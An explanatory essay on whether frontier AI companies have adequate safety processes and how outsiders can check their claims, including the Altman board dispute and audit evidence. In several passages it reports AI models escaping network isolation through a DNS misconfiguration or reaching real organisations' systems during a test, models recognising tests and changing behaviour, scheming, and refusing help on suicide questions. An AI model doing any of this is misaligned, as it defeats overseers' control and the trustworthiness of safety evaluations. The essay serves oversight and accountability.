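# Whether frontier AI companies have adequate safety processes, and how outsiders can check what they say about them

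## What counts as a formal safety process

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, and includes companies that substantially extend an existing model as well as those that train one from scratch. These developers say they have procedures for finding out whether a model is dangerous and for limiting the harm it can do. They focus mostly on large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks, and models that their operators can no longer reliably direct or shut down.

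A formal safety process is a written procedure that specifies in advance what happens when a sign of danger appears. A complete one has six parts: a trigger, the evidence required, a named person or body that decides, a record of the decision, a consequence, and a rule for exceptions. Writing these down beforehand leaves people less room to reargue them the week before a launch. It also lets others check afterwards whether the procedure was followed.

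Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's rule for responding to security alerts during training. Automated monitors check the models for activity such as unauthorised access and data theft. When an alert points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the affected activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as a safety rule should. An outsider would still want to know where the teams record their verdict and who, if anyone, may let a run continue after the 30 minutes.

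That last point, the exception, can undo all the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that when OpenAI revised its main safety policy in April 2025, it reserved the option to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk did not rise. Because the exception and its condition are in writing, critics can ask whether the condition was met, which they could not do with an unwritten exception.

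Companies' safety policies often lack part of a formal process. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine developers, found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability that requires stated safeguards) to a deployment decision. Without such a procedure, a threshold does not bind anyone. The index also could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores each part of a policy separately. It gave one company's policy 90% for its management risk committee, 75% for its go/no-go rules and 0% for naming an owner for each risk.

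A safety team can do excellent work without the power to stop a launch, so having one is different from having a formal safety process. A research programme produces knowledge that a process may use, but nobody has to act on a paper about deceptive behaviour in models. Value statements are the easiest to distinguish from a process. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets frontier AI laws, includes the sentence "We build for safety at every step", and it is hard to imagine a record that would show OpenAI had failed to do so.

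Informal habits cause more confusion because they look like rules when written down. According to the same document, OpenAI has, as a precaution, treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This is sensible, but the wording only describes what OpenAI has done, so the company could stop without breaking a commitment.

### The main kinds

Most of the other processes depend on the safety framework, a developer's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Its core is a set of capability thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists three other components: planned measures for each threshold, commitments to test for the capabilities, and contingency plans for emergencies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". The company may not release a model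 that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At "Critical", this requirement begins during development, even if no release is planned.

Pre-release testing supplies the evidence. Evaluators put dangerous requests to a model and score its answers, and red-teamers try to break its safeguards with role play or repeated questioning. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic warned in November 2026 that a model may refuse a request once and comply after several follow-ups, so a test built from single prompts will miss the failure. Tests of a model's abilities can underestimate them because testers may not find the best way to draw them out, so OpenAI treats the result of one round of testing as a lower bound.

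A system card is a developer's report on the tests and safeguards of one model. Strictly speaking, it is a record and not a procedure, and the developer chooses what goes into it. Brundage and colleagues point out that readers can rarely tell from this sort of public information whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The idea comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) said that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), but called full safety cases an aspiration. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.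 Because the term has been used for both an ideal and a current practice, it helps to ask which one a company means.

An internal review group reads the evidence and forms a view. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. It recommends the safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The Future of Life Institute wants to remove leadership's power to override the group. Its proposal shows why a review group's authority to decide, rather than only advise, matters more than its name.

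A board committee may oversee these decisions, as the Safety and Security Committee does at OpenAI. However, directors largely see what managers show them. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) say in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that boards and senior managers, among others, may not know whether their company follows its framework.

Incident response begins when something has gone wrong, or may have. An automated monitor, an employee, a user, a regulator or a press report can trigger OpenAI's plan. Staff then grade the severity, look for the cause, contain the damage and decide whether the law requires a report. Afterwards the company "may" write a retrospective "if needed", so one of the most useful records is optional.

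Internal auditors are employees who check whether their colleagues followed a process but do not run it themselves. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which people did better work when they expected an audit. But they note that outsiders may doubt whether a company's review of itself is reliable.

Finally, a channel for employee concerns lets staff report a danger or a broken rule, ideally to someone other than the manager responsible for it. Some developers appear to lack one. For example, the Future of Life Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at the Chinese company Z.ai.

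### One model, from training to release

Suppose a developer is about to train what it expects to be its most capable model. OpenAI divides the life of such a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. The same stages can be used for any company.

Before training starts, the framework should list the thresholds the model might reach. The company should also write a training-stage safety case, or a modest version of one, that sets out how it will contain the model, what the monitors will look for, and which results would stop the run. During the run, the monitors produce logs and testers examine checkpoints (saved intermediate versions of the model). Each serious alert should have an entry recording the time, who judged it, and the verdict. If a checkpoint comes close to a threshold, the testers'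 report should reach the review group while the company can still stop the run.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff start using the model, often well before the public hears of it. Earlier writers used the term only for systems available exclusively inside the developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any model that does privileged work there, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. This broader definition is better for checking safety, because a model that maintains the company's code is still a risk to that code after its public release.

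Internal deployment is risky because of what the model can access. OpenAI employees can connect an internally deployed model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November post. Charnock and colleagues explain that a model with hidden faults, or one that an attacker had compromised, could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in software or poison its successor's training data, even without a public release. A proper gate at this stage would therefore produce a record of test results, a recommendation, a signed approval, the permitted uses and who has access.

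Practice has lagged behind. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) concluded that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said that outside tests for situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offence came before broad internal use, while another said its outside tests finished only afterwards. A year later the institute was still urging OpenAI to evaluate these risks before broad internal use. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases". However, OpenAI now says it monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, which is a real extension of its coverage if the monitoring is effective.

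Release is the stage with the most paperwork. Testers examine the version that customers will get, with its safeguards in place, and preferably a version without them as well, because a model may refuse tasks it is able to do. The review group makes its recommendation and leadership decides. OpenAI says it also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that justification. Stating those conditions is valuable because the approval can lapse if they occur. The company publishes the system card at about the same time. It then monitors the model and responds to incidents, and it should send the model back to the review group after a serious surprise.

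### Five questions that people run together

People arguing about AI companies often confuse five questions about a safety process: whether it exists, what it requires, whether the company followed it, whether it works, and whether it is enough. A good answer to one is not evidence of a good answer to the next.

Whether the 30-minute alert rule exists, whether it is followed and whether it works are separate questions. OpenAI says it has the rule, which requires a pause unless the teams can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. To learn whether the teams followed it, one would compare the timestamps of a given month's alerts with the pauses. Whether the rule works depends partly on the monitors, because following it doesn't help if a dangerous action never raises an alert. It also depends on speed. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of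 a concern surfacing, and the teams then have their own 30 minutes, so an hour could pass without anyone breaking the rule. OpenAI says it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家. Whether an hour is too long to decide depends on what the model could do in that time, which compliance records don't show.

A safety process can also exist and fail. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns site names into network addresses, and gained limited internet access despite its network isolation. OpenAI's response was costly. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports.

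Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance (whether a company follows its framework) from adequacy (whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risk). They also sort the evidence a reviewer might use into four types. Structural information, such as published policies and organisation charts, shows how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural information, such as internal reports, and operational information, such as staff interviews, help show whether it does so. Technical information covers the models, code and monitoring systems, and without it reviewers can say little about whether a safeguard works. Answering the last of the five questions requires all of this evidence and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, on which informed people disagree.

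### What the public sees and what stays inside

The table shows the usual pattern and is based largely on Brundage and colleagues' list of records. Companies differ, and a serious incident sometimes leads to the release of material that would otherwise have stayed private.

| Record | What it holds | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Thresholds and required safeguards | The public, sometimes only in summary |
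| System card | Tests and safeguards for one model | The public, around release |
| Reports on internal use and on models under California and EU rules | Risk assessments, descriptions of use | Regulators |
| Safety case or risk justification | The argument that a model is safe enough | Mostly insiders |
| Review group advice, approval emails, decision logs | Who decided what, when and on what evidence | Insiders |
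| Board minutes | What directors heard and did | Insiders |
| Monitoring logs and intervention records | Alerts, verdicts, pauses | Insiders, and lately some outside assessors |
| Incident files, internal audits, employee reports | Failures and complaints | Insiders; regulators for some incidents |

Even a published policy may be a shortened version of a longer document. OpenAI, for example, describes its governance framework as the publicly available summary of the Safety and Security Framework it keeps under the EU code of practice.

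Outsiders are starting to get slightly more access to AI developers' internal records. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to non-public material. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will see training data, flagged behaviours and intervention records for selected models. Outsiders have almost never had access to these records, which are the ones they would most want to see.

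Companies have a fair case for keeping some of this private. A detailed account of how a monitor works, including its blind spots, could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the detail to regulators and trusted third parties. The case for secrecy is much weaker for records such as the date a review group approved a model, or the fact that leadership overruled the group, because it is harder to see what an attacker would gain from them.

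## Why false statements about safety processes matter

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later, after employees protested. The directors governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and their job was to put the public good ahead of profit. Part of the dispute was whether Altman had told them the truth about OpenAI's safety processes.

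### What Altman told the board

Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University who had joined OpenAI's board in 2021, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Sam Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes (transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*). As a result, she said, they could not know how well the processes worked or what needed to change. She also said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman lied to other directors to get her removed after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic.

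Toner gave no example of a wrong statement about a safety process, so outsiders had only her general claim. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, provided details in 2025 in an excerpt from her book about Altman. According to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, Hagey drew on dozens of interviews with insiders. Three of the episodes she describes involve the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had set up to review AI systems before release.

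The first took place in the winter of 2022. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This episode fits Toner's complaint best because Altman made a specific statement about a specific process. The joint board's approval records would show whether his statement was true. Without them, the public has Hagey's reporting, which here appears to rely on what Toner found out. It is also unclear whether the joint board had rejected the other two enhancements or had not yet decided on them.

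The India test is harder to judge. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* summarises Hagey's version, in which Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. In that version, an independent director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. The New Yorker's own investigation, published in April 2026, drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, which reported the investigation's findings, Microsoft went ahead with the test against OpenAI's advice, running it through Bing on people who did not know they were using GPT-4.

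Both investigations found that the test bypassed the joint board, but accounts of Altman's role conflict. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leadership did not learn of the test at the time. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #12*, his detailed commentary on Hagey's excerpt, says that Altman allowed it. If Altman did not yet know about the test when the board met, he could not have concealed it from the board at that meeting.

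The third episode concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Hagey reported that Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need to go through the joint board. The company's top lawyer denied saying this. Murati was later questioned under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, accusing the company of abandoning its charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. In a recorded deposition, a lawyer asked Murati whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling her the truth. She answered "No," according to TechYes (2026), which reposted a report from The Verge. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. Tasha McCauley, another former director, also testified that Altman had misstated the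 legal department's position, according to a trial report carried by SarkariForms.

These accounts are less independent than they look. Zvi notes that Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder and director who collected dozens of examples of alleged dishonesty, took much of his evidence from screenshots of Murati's Slack messages. Hagey's reporting and McCauley's testimony may therefore also go back to Murati. She is still a good witness, because she took part in the conversation, checked it with the lawyer, and doesn't seem to have wanted Altman gone. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023, although she has since co-founded her own AI company. Her answer is strong evidence that the statement was wrong, but weaker evidence that Altman knew it was, since he could have misunderstood his lawyers.

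Other testimony concerned Altman's honesty in general. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo in 2023 that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever also said he later backed Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. His testimony about the memo makes it more plausible that Altman misinformed the board, but it cannot show what Altman said about a particular safety review.

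### The replies and the WilmerHale review

Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer said that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, he answered, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). OpenAI argued that the suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor.

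Two years earlier, OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked for comment on Toner's interview (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). However, Bret Taylor, the chair of its new board, sent the podcast a statement. He said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues" and cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale. He said the review had concluded that the old board's decision to fire Altman was not based on concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. He added that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return.

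Taylor's list does not include statements to the board, which Toner had complained about. Directors can fire a chief executive for misinforming them about safety reviews without thinking any product is dangerous, so Taylor and Toner could both be right. Zvi, who thinks Altman deserved to be fired, also says the reason was ordinary misconduct and not a dispute over AI safety. 80,000 Hours, which makes a podcast on global problems, acknowledged that journalists who investigated the firing said safety wasn't the issue.

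OpenAI announced the outcome of the review in March 2024. The forum thread *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* quotes the main findings. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" when it fired Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to address their concerns. This criticism is fair, because the directors had themselves complained about missing information.

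These findings concern whether the directors were allowed to fire Altman and whether they had to, so they don't settle whether his statements about the joint board were accurate. The full report might contain more on this, but Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that employees, the press and the public had not received it.

The trial also did not settle whether Murati was right about GPT-4 Turbo, because Musk's claims were about OpenAI's charitable mission. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

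### Five kinds of wrong statement

Altman's statement that "the joint board approved three enhancements" is false if the board approved only one, but whether it was also a lie depends on what he believed. If he had misread a report, or confused what OpenAI submitted with what the board approved, it would have been an honest mistake. Outsiders can rarely see what a speaker believed, but they can ask what he had been told beforehand and whether he corrected himself once he knew better. A long run of errors that all favour the speaker is also hard to explain by chance, although people who already distrust someone are more likely to notice and remember such errors. Toner said that Altman always had an innocuous explanation for any single case, and that the directors lost trust in him over years.

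A true statement can also mislead by leaving something out. If Altman knew about the India test, his silence at the board meeting is an example of misleading by omission, and some of what he told the US Senate in 2023 may be another. In *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, he described OpenAI as "an entirely independent company" governed by its nonprofit, and said that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control it. A senator could have accepted all of this without learning that Microsoft had already tested GPT-4 on the public without the joint board's approval. If Altman did not know about the test either, he did not omit it on purpose, but the senator would still not have learned of it.

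Some false statements about safety processes used to be true. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework and stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Anyone who kept repeating the old description after that was wrong, even though nobody had lied. Dating the description and naming the policy version would prevent most errors of this kind.

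A broken promise is a different case, because a promise is neither true nor false when someone makes it. In July 2023 OpenAI launched its Superalignment team to work out how people could keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. The company pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He said it had become clear to him that management did not intend to give the team the resources it had promised, Hetzner reports. OpenAI then disbanded the team and, according to the Sun Journal, moved it into other parts of the company.

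Leike's account is serious evidence that OpenAI was not keeping its promise, since he would have known what his team received. But Hetzner gives no figure for how much compute that was, and the pledge was hard to check from outside. OpenAI promised 20% of its 2023 stock of compute and gave itself until 2027 to deliver it. People often shorten this to "20% of its compute", which would be a much larger amount because it would have grown with the company. If OpenAI had published a yearly target and a running total, the public could have learned that it was falling behind without anyone resigning.

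### Who relies on these statements

Directors depend most directly on what executives tell them. Toner described Altman as the board's main source of information about the company. A director who believes that the joint board approved all three enhancements has no reason to ask about the two it did not approve, and may allow a release she would otherwise have stopped. OpenAI's first safety framework, published in December 2023, gave the board the right to reverse leadership's safety decisions. ETV Bharat reports that it also required the internal Safety Advisory Group to send its reports to the board and leadership at the same time. This was sensible because the reports no longer had to pass through the chief executive first, but the right to reverse decisions is still of little use if the reports are wrong.

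If regulators and legislators wrongly believe that an independent body reviews every major release, they may leave safety to the companies rather than inspect them or write new rules. Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". To weigh that argument, people need to know whether the reviews that companies describe took place.

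Customers may rely on a developer's tests and do fewer of their own. A hospital that wrongly thinks a model has passed a thorough review might connect it to patient records too early. An insurer with the same belief would set the premium too low. It would also charge a careless developer the same as a careful one, which removes a financial reward for being careful.

Investors have a growing stake in whether companies' statements about their safety processes are true. Ortutay and O'Brien reported in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's AI business were all moving towards selling shares to the public, with OpenAI valued at $852 billion. An investor who trusts a safety process that does not work will underestimate the chance of a serious accident, a lawsuit or a forced withdrawal of a product. They may also press managers to release models faster, believing the company would catch any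 serious danger in time.

Rival companies use these statements to judge how cautious they can be without falling behind. OpenAI's framework has an explicit exception for cases where a competitor is less careful, so a false report that a competitor has no protections could lead OpenAI to weaken its own. A competitor's empty boast could also persuade a company that its own weak procedures are normal for the industry.

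Employees stake their careers, and often their savings, on what a company says about safety. According to Piedmont Exedra, Rosie Campbell testified that OpenAI's mission had attracted her to the company and that she left after it dissolved her team, which worked on the risks of highly capable AI. She and other former employees, most of whom had worked on safety and policy, had earlier asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. People who speak against their own financial interest deserve more trust than the parties to the suit.

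Staff are also best placed to notice a missing review, but a false assurance can stop them from looking. An engineer who hears that the lawyers have cleared a model to skip the joint board will probably carry on working. Murati exposed the discrepancy just by asking the lawyer.

### Why honest companies lose

When buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, they pay an average price for both, and the sellers of good products leave the market. The economist George Akerlof made this argument about used cars in 1970, and it also applies to safety claims.

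False claims about safety reviews can make real reviews unprofitable, as an example with invented figures shows. Customers will pay 100 for a model that has been through a real safety review and 80 for one that has not, and a real review costs the developer 15. If customers can tell which models were reviewed, a developer keeps 85 with a review and 80 without one, so the review is worth doing. But if every developer claims to have done a review, and customers know that half are lying but not which ones, they will pay 90 to anyone who makes the claim. An honest developer then keeps 75 after paying for its review, while a liar keeps 90. The honest developer would have kept 80 if it had skipped the review and admitted it.

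With these figures, the review pays for itself only if more than three-quarters of the claims are true. Below that share, honest developers have a financial reason to stop reviewing their models. As they stop, the share of true claims falls further, and so does the price. Liars earn more than honest developers whatever the share, because they collect the same price without paying for the review.

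In real markets, many customers care more about a model's abilities than about its safety review, and some developers would do the review at a loss. Still, the example shows why the OpenAI case shouldn't lead people to dismiss every company's safety claims. Zvi, although very critical of Altman, thinks OpenAI has handled its releases more responsibly than many other developers. Campbell, who testified for Musk's side, said that Musk's company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. If the public distrusts all developers equally, the least careful ones gain the most. Honest companies benefit when outsiders can check each claim, even if the companies find the checking unpleasant.

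### When critics are wrong

Outsiders also do damage when they wrongly say that a company has no safety process. The company gets no credit for the process it paid for, and customers, regulators and rivals act on a false belief, just as they would if the company had lied.

For example, OpenAI did have safety processes before GPT-4's release, and Toner's complaint was that accounts of them were inaccurate. By Hagey's account, the joint board had approved only one of three enhancements, so it was not approving everything it reviewed. Toner also testified that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. By that description, the process was weak but improving.

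Accusations also tend to grow as people repeat them. Murati testified about whether one model had to go through the joint board. Musk's lawyer then asked David Schizer, a paid expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was right about the principle, but Piedmont Exedra makes clear that he was answering a hypothetical, so his answer is not evidence that the episode happened. Even if the model skipped the joint board, others at OpenAI may have tested it.

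Journalists can introduce errors without meaning to exaggerate. In retelling Hagey's excerpt, Business Today (2025) wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-4 without full board approval, while Windows Central wrote that Microsoft had tested it without the joint safety board's approval. Someone who read only Business Today would blame OpenAI instead of Microsoft, and might well think the report was about OpenAI's own board.

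A critic can avoid many such mistakes by claiming only what their search supports. For example, the Future of Life Institute reported that it had found no procedure at xAI linking thresholds to deployment decisions, which allows for the possibility that xAI had one it had not published. Saying that xAI has no such procedure would require stronger evidence, such as the company's own admission.

Critics should also correct their errors where their readers will see them. Zvi's commentary on the Hagey excerpt originally said that the investor Peter Thiel had claimed half of the country shared certain beliefs about AI risk. A reader pointed out that Thiel had said half of the company, meaning OpenAI. Zvi replied, "good catch! Will confirm and then fix", and the post now says "company". This error was small and did not concern a safety process, but the same steps would work for one that did. A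 critic who had wrongly reported that a company lacked a review board would need to check the objection, correct the text, and tell anyone known to have repeated the claim.

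## Turning a company's statement into questions that can be checked

Suppose an AI company's website says, as many could, "All our frontier models undergo rigorous safety testing before release." The company could believe this was true even if it tested one model for months and another for an afternoon, and never tested a third because only its own staff use it.

Before checking a statement like this, an outsider has to establish which models it covers, what stage and date it refers to, what standard it uses, who did the work, and whether the verb expresses a duty or only an intention.

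### Six things to pin down

A company that makes a claim about its "frontier" models can decide which models count. It might leave out an update to an older model, or a small model that is unusually good at one dangerous task. To prevent this, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rules would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and any model that a paper reports testing for abilities such as helping with biological weapons, whatever the result.

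"Before release" leaves out models that a company uses only internally. In Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said that companies had often not put internal safeguards in place. One way to cover these models is to assess a company at regular intervals, not only when it launches something. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the AI agents that companies were using internally.

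Dates matter because models change faster than the documents about them. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks were low, but they were judging its models as of 15 July. As a verdict on Anthropic's current models, the review was already nearly four months out of date on the day it was published.

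"Rigorous" has no agreed meaning, so it helps to ask what result would have counted as a failure. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims, such as a model refusing 94% of the harmful prompts in a named test, from normative claims, such as the model being safe enough to release. Outsiders can check the 94% by rerunning the test, but checking the normative claim also requires a reason why 94% is enough. Companies sometimes make a standard harder to check when they revise it. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the next version referred only to "historical rates".

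Kumari reports that companies still do much of their safety testing themselves. When outsiders take part, "independently tested" could mean a week testing the public product or months working inside the company. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template for reporting such work, with six headings: the auditor's identity, scope, methods, access, integrity of the process, and who reviewed the results.

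Finally, the verb affects how much a company has committed to. Saying that it "will" test its models creates a duty it can break, whereas a company that only "aims to" test them can fail to do so without breaking its word. The invented sentence uses "undergo", which only describes a habit. Changes between versions of a policy are especially worth checking. Google DeepMind used to say that it "will" update its safety cases through red-teaming and revised threat models, and now says that it "may" do so if its monitoring shows a need.

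A commitment that a company "will" act if its model crosses a threshold also gives the company a reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Outsiders checking such a commitment should therefore look hardest at who judges whether the threshold has been crossed.

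### Seven claims in one sentence

The table splits the invented sentence into seven smaller claims.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company tested every frontier model it released | A full list of models and updates, each with a test report | One released model that nobody tested | The company, though anyone can list its public models |
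| The tests covered the main dangers | A test plan with a result for each danger | No test for a danger named in the company's own framework | The public, if the system card is complete; otherwise the company |
| Testing finished before release | Dated results from before the launch approval | A test that ended after launch | The company and any outside testers |
| Customers got the version that the testers examined | Matching version numbers and safeguard settings | Further training or weaker safeguards without a retest | The company's engineers |
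| The tests were rigorous | The methods, a pass mark chosen beforehand, and similar results from outside experts | Outsiders easily draw out a dangerous ability that the tests missed | The company and outside testers; sometimes anyone with an account |
| The testers were competent and free to report bad news | Their qualifications, contracts and publication rights | A manager who buried or softened a result | The testers and other staff |
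| A bad result could have stopped the release | A written rule, and a case in which the company delayed or fixed a model | A release after a failed test, with no fix | The review group, leadership and board |

The last claim isn't in the sentence, because a model that fails every test has still undergone testing. But most readers will assume that the company would have acted on a failure, so it is worth asking the company whether it would have.

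Because the first claim includes the word "all", a single untested model is enough to refute it. Confirming it takes a complete list of models, which only the company has. An outsider with little time should start with the public models and their launch dates.

It can be difficult to establish whether customers got the tested version. OpenAI points out that the software around a model, which it calls the harness, can affect how the model uses tools or recovers from mistakes, so two tests of the same model can give different results. Training records may also contain evidence about rigour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that examining only the final version will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. It wants outsiders to also study earlier versions and how the developer responded to warning signs.

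The sentence is true as readers understand it only if all seven claims are true. If each claim were 90% likely and independent of the others, there would be about a 48% chance that all seven were true. The actual chance would be higher, because a company that is careful about one thing is usually careful about others.

### Which evidence deserves more weight

The main kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, are the company's word, a published document, a result that outsiders can repeat, a report from an examiner with inside access, and evidence given under legal compulsion. This order is only a rough guide. Outsiders who repeat a test can learn whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but not whether the company's board read the results.

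A company can easily make claims about its safety processes, and these claims are often so vague that they are hard to disprove. They are useful mainly because they give outsiders something to check.

A published document usually contains more detail, but even an honest one can be wrong. Anthropic originally rated the risk from its models in February 2026 as very low, but later raised the rating to low because its report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Contractors chat with Anthropic's models on these platforms, and, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the models had run there without their usual protection. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but until then readers had a rating that left out one of the ways the models could cause harm.

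A company's documents can also describe the system it meant to build rather than the one it built. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic told its model Claude, in the prompt, that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the test machines online, and three Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. Anyone who relied on the prompt as a record of the test conditions would have been badly misled.

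Outsiders can check a repeatable result without having to trust anyone. For example, xAI claimed that its models refused almost all harmful requests. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* disputed this because the model did not refuse direct requests about making a chemical weapon. The post also said that xAI's safeguards might be deliberately narrow but effective. The test was therefore good evidence against xAI's broad claim, but weaker evidence that its safeguards had failed.

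However, repeating a test does not correct its flaws. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) explains that models can increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A test can also measure the wrong thing. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. Such a model would score well on a test that counts refusals but would fail people who need help.

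Examiners with inside access can see evidence that other outsiders can't, but some see far more than others. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions. For the November review of automated research, METR also had extensive non-public data. It thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk was low. Public disagreement like this is a good sign that the examiner is doing more than repeating the company's view.

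Readers still have to trust part of an examiner's reasoning without seeing the evidence. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that the public version left out some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. To help readers judge such work, Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by assurance level, and Apollo Research wants assessments to address specific claims and report publicly on each.

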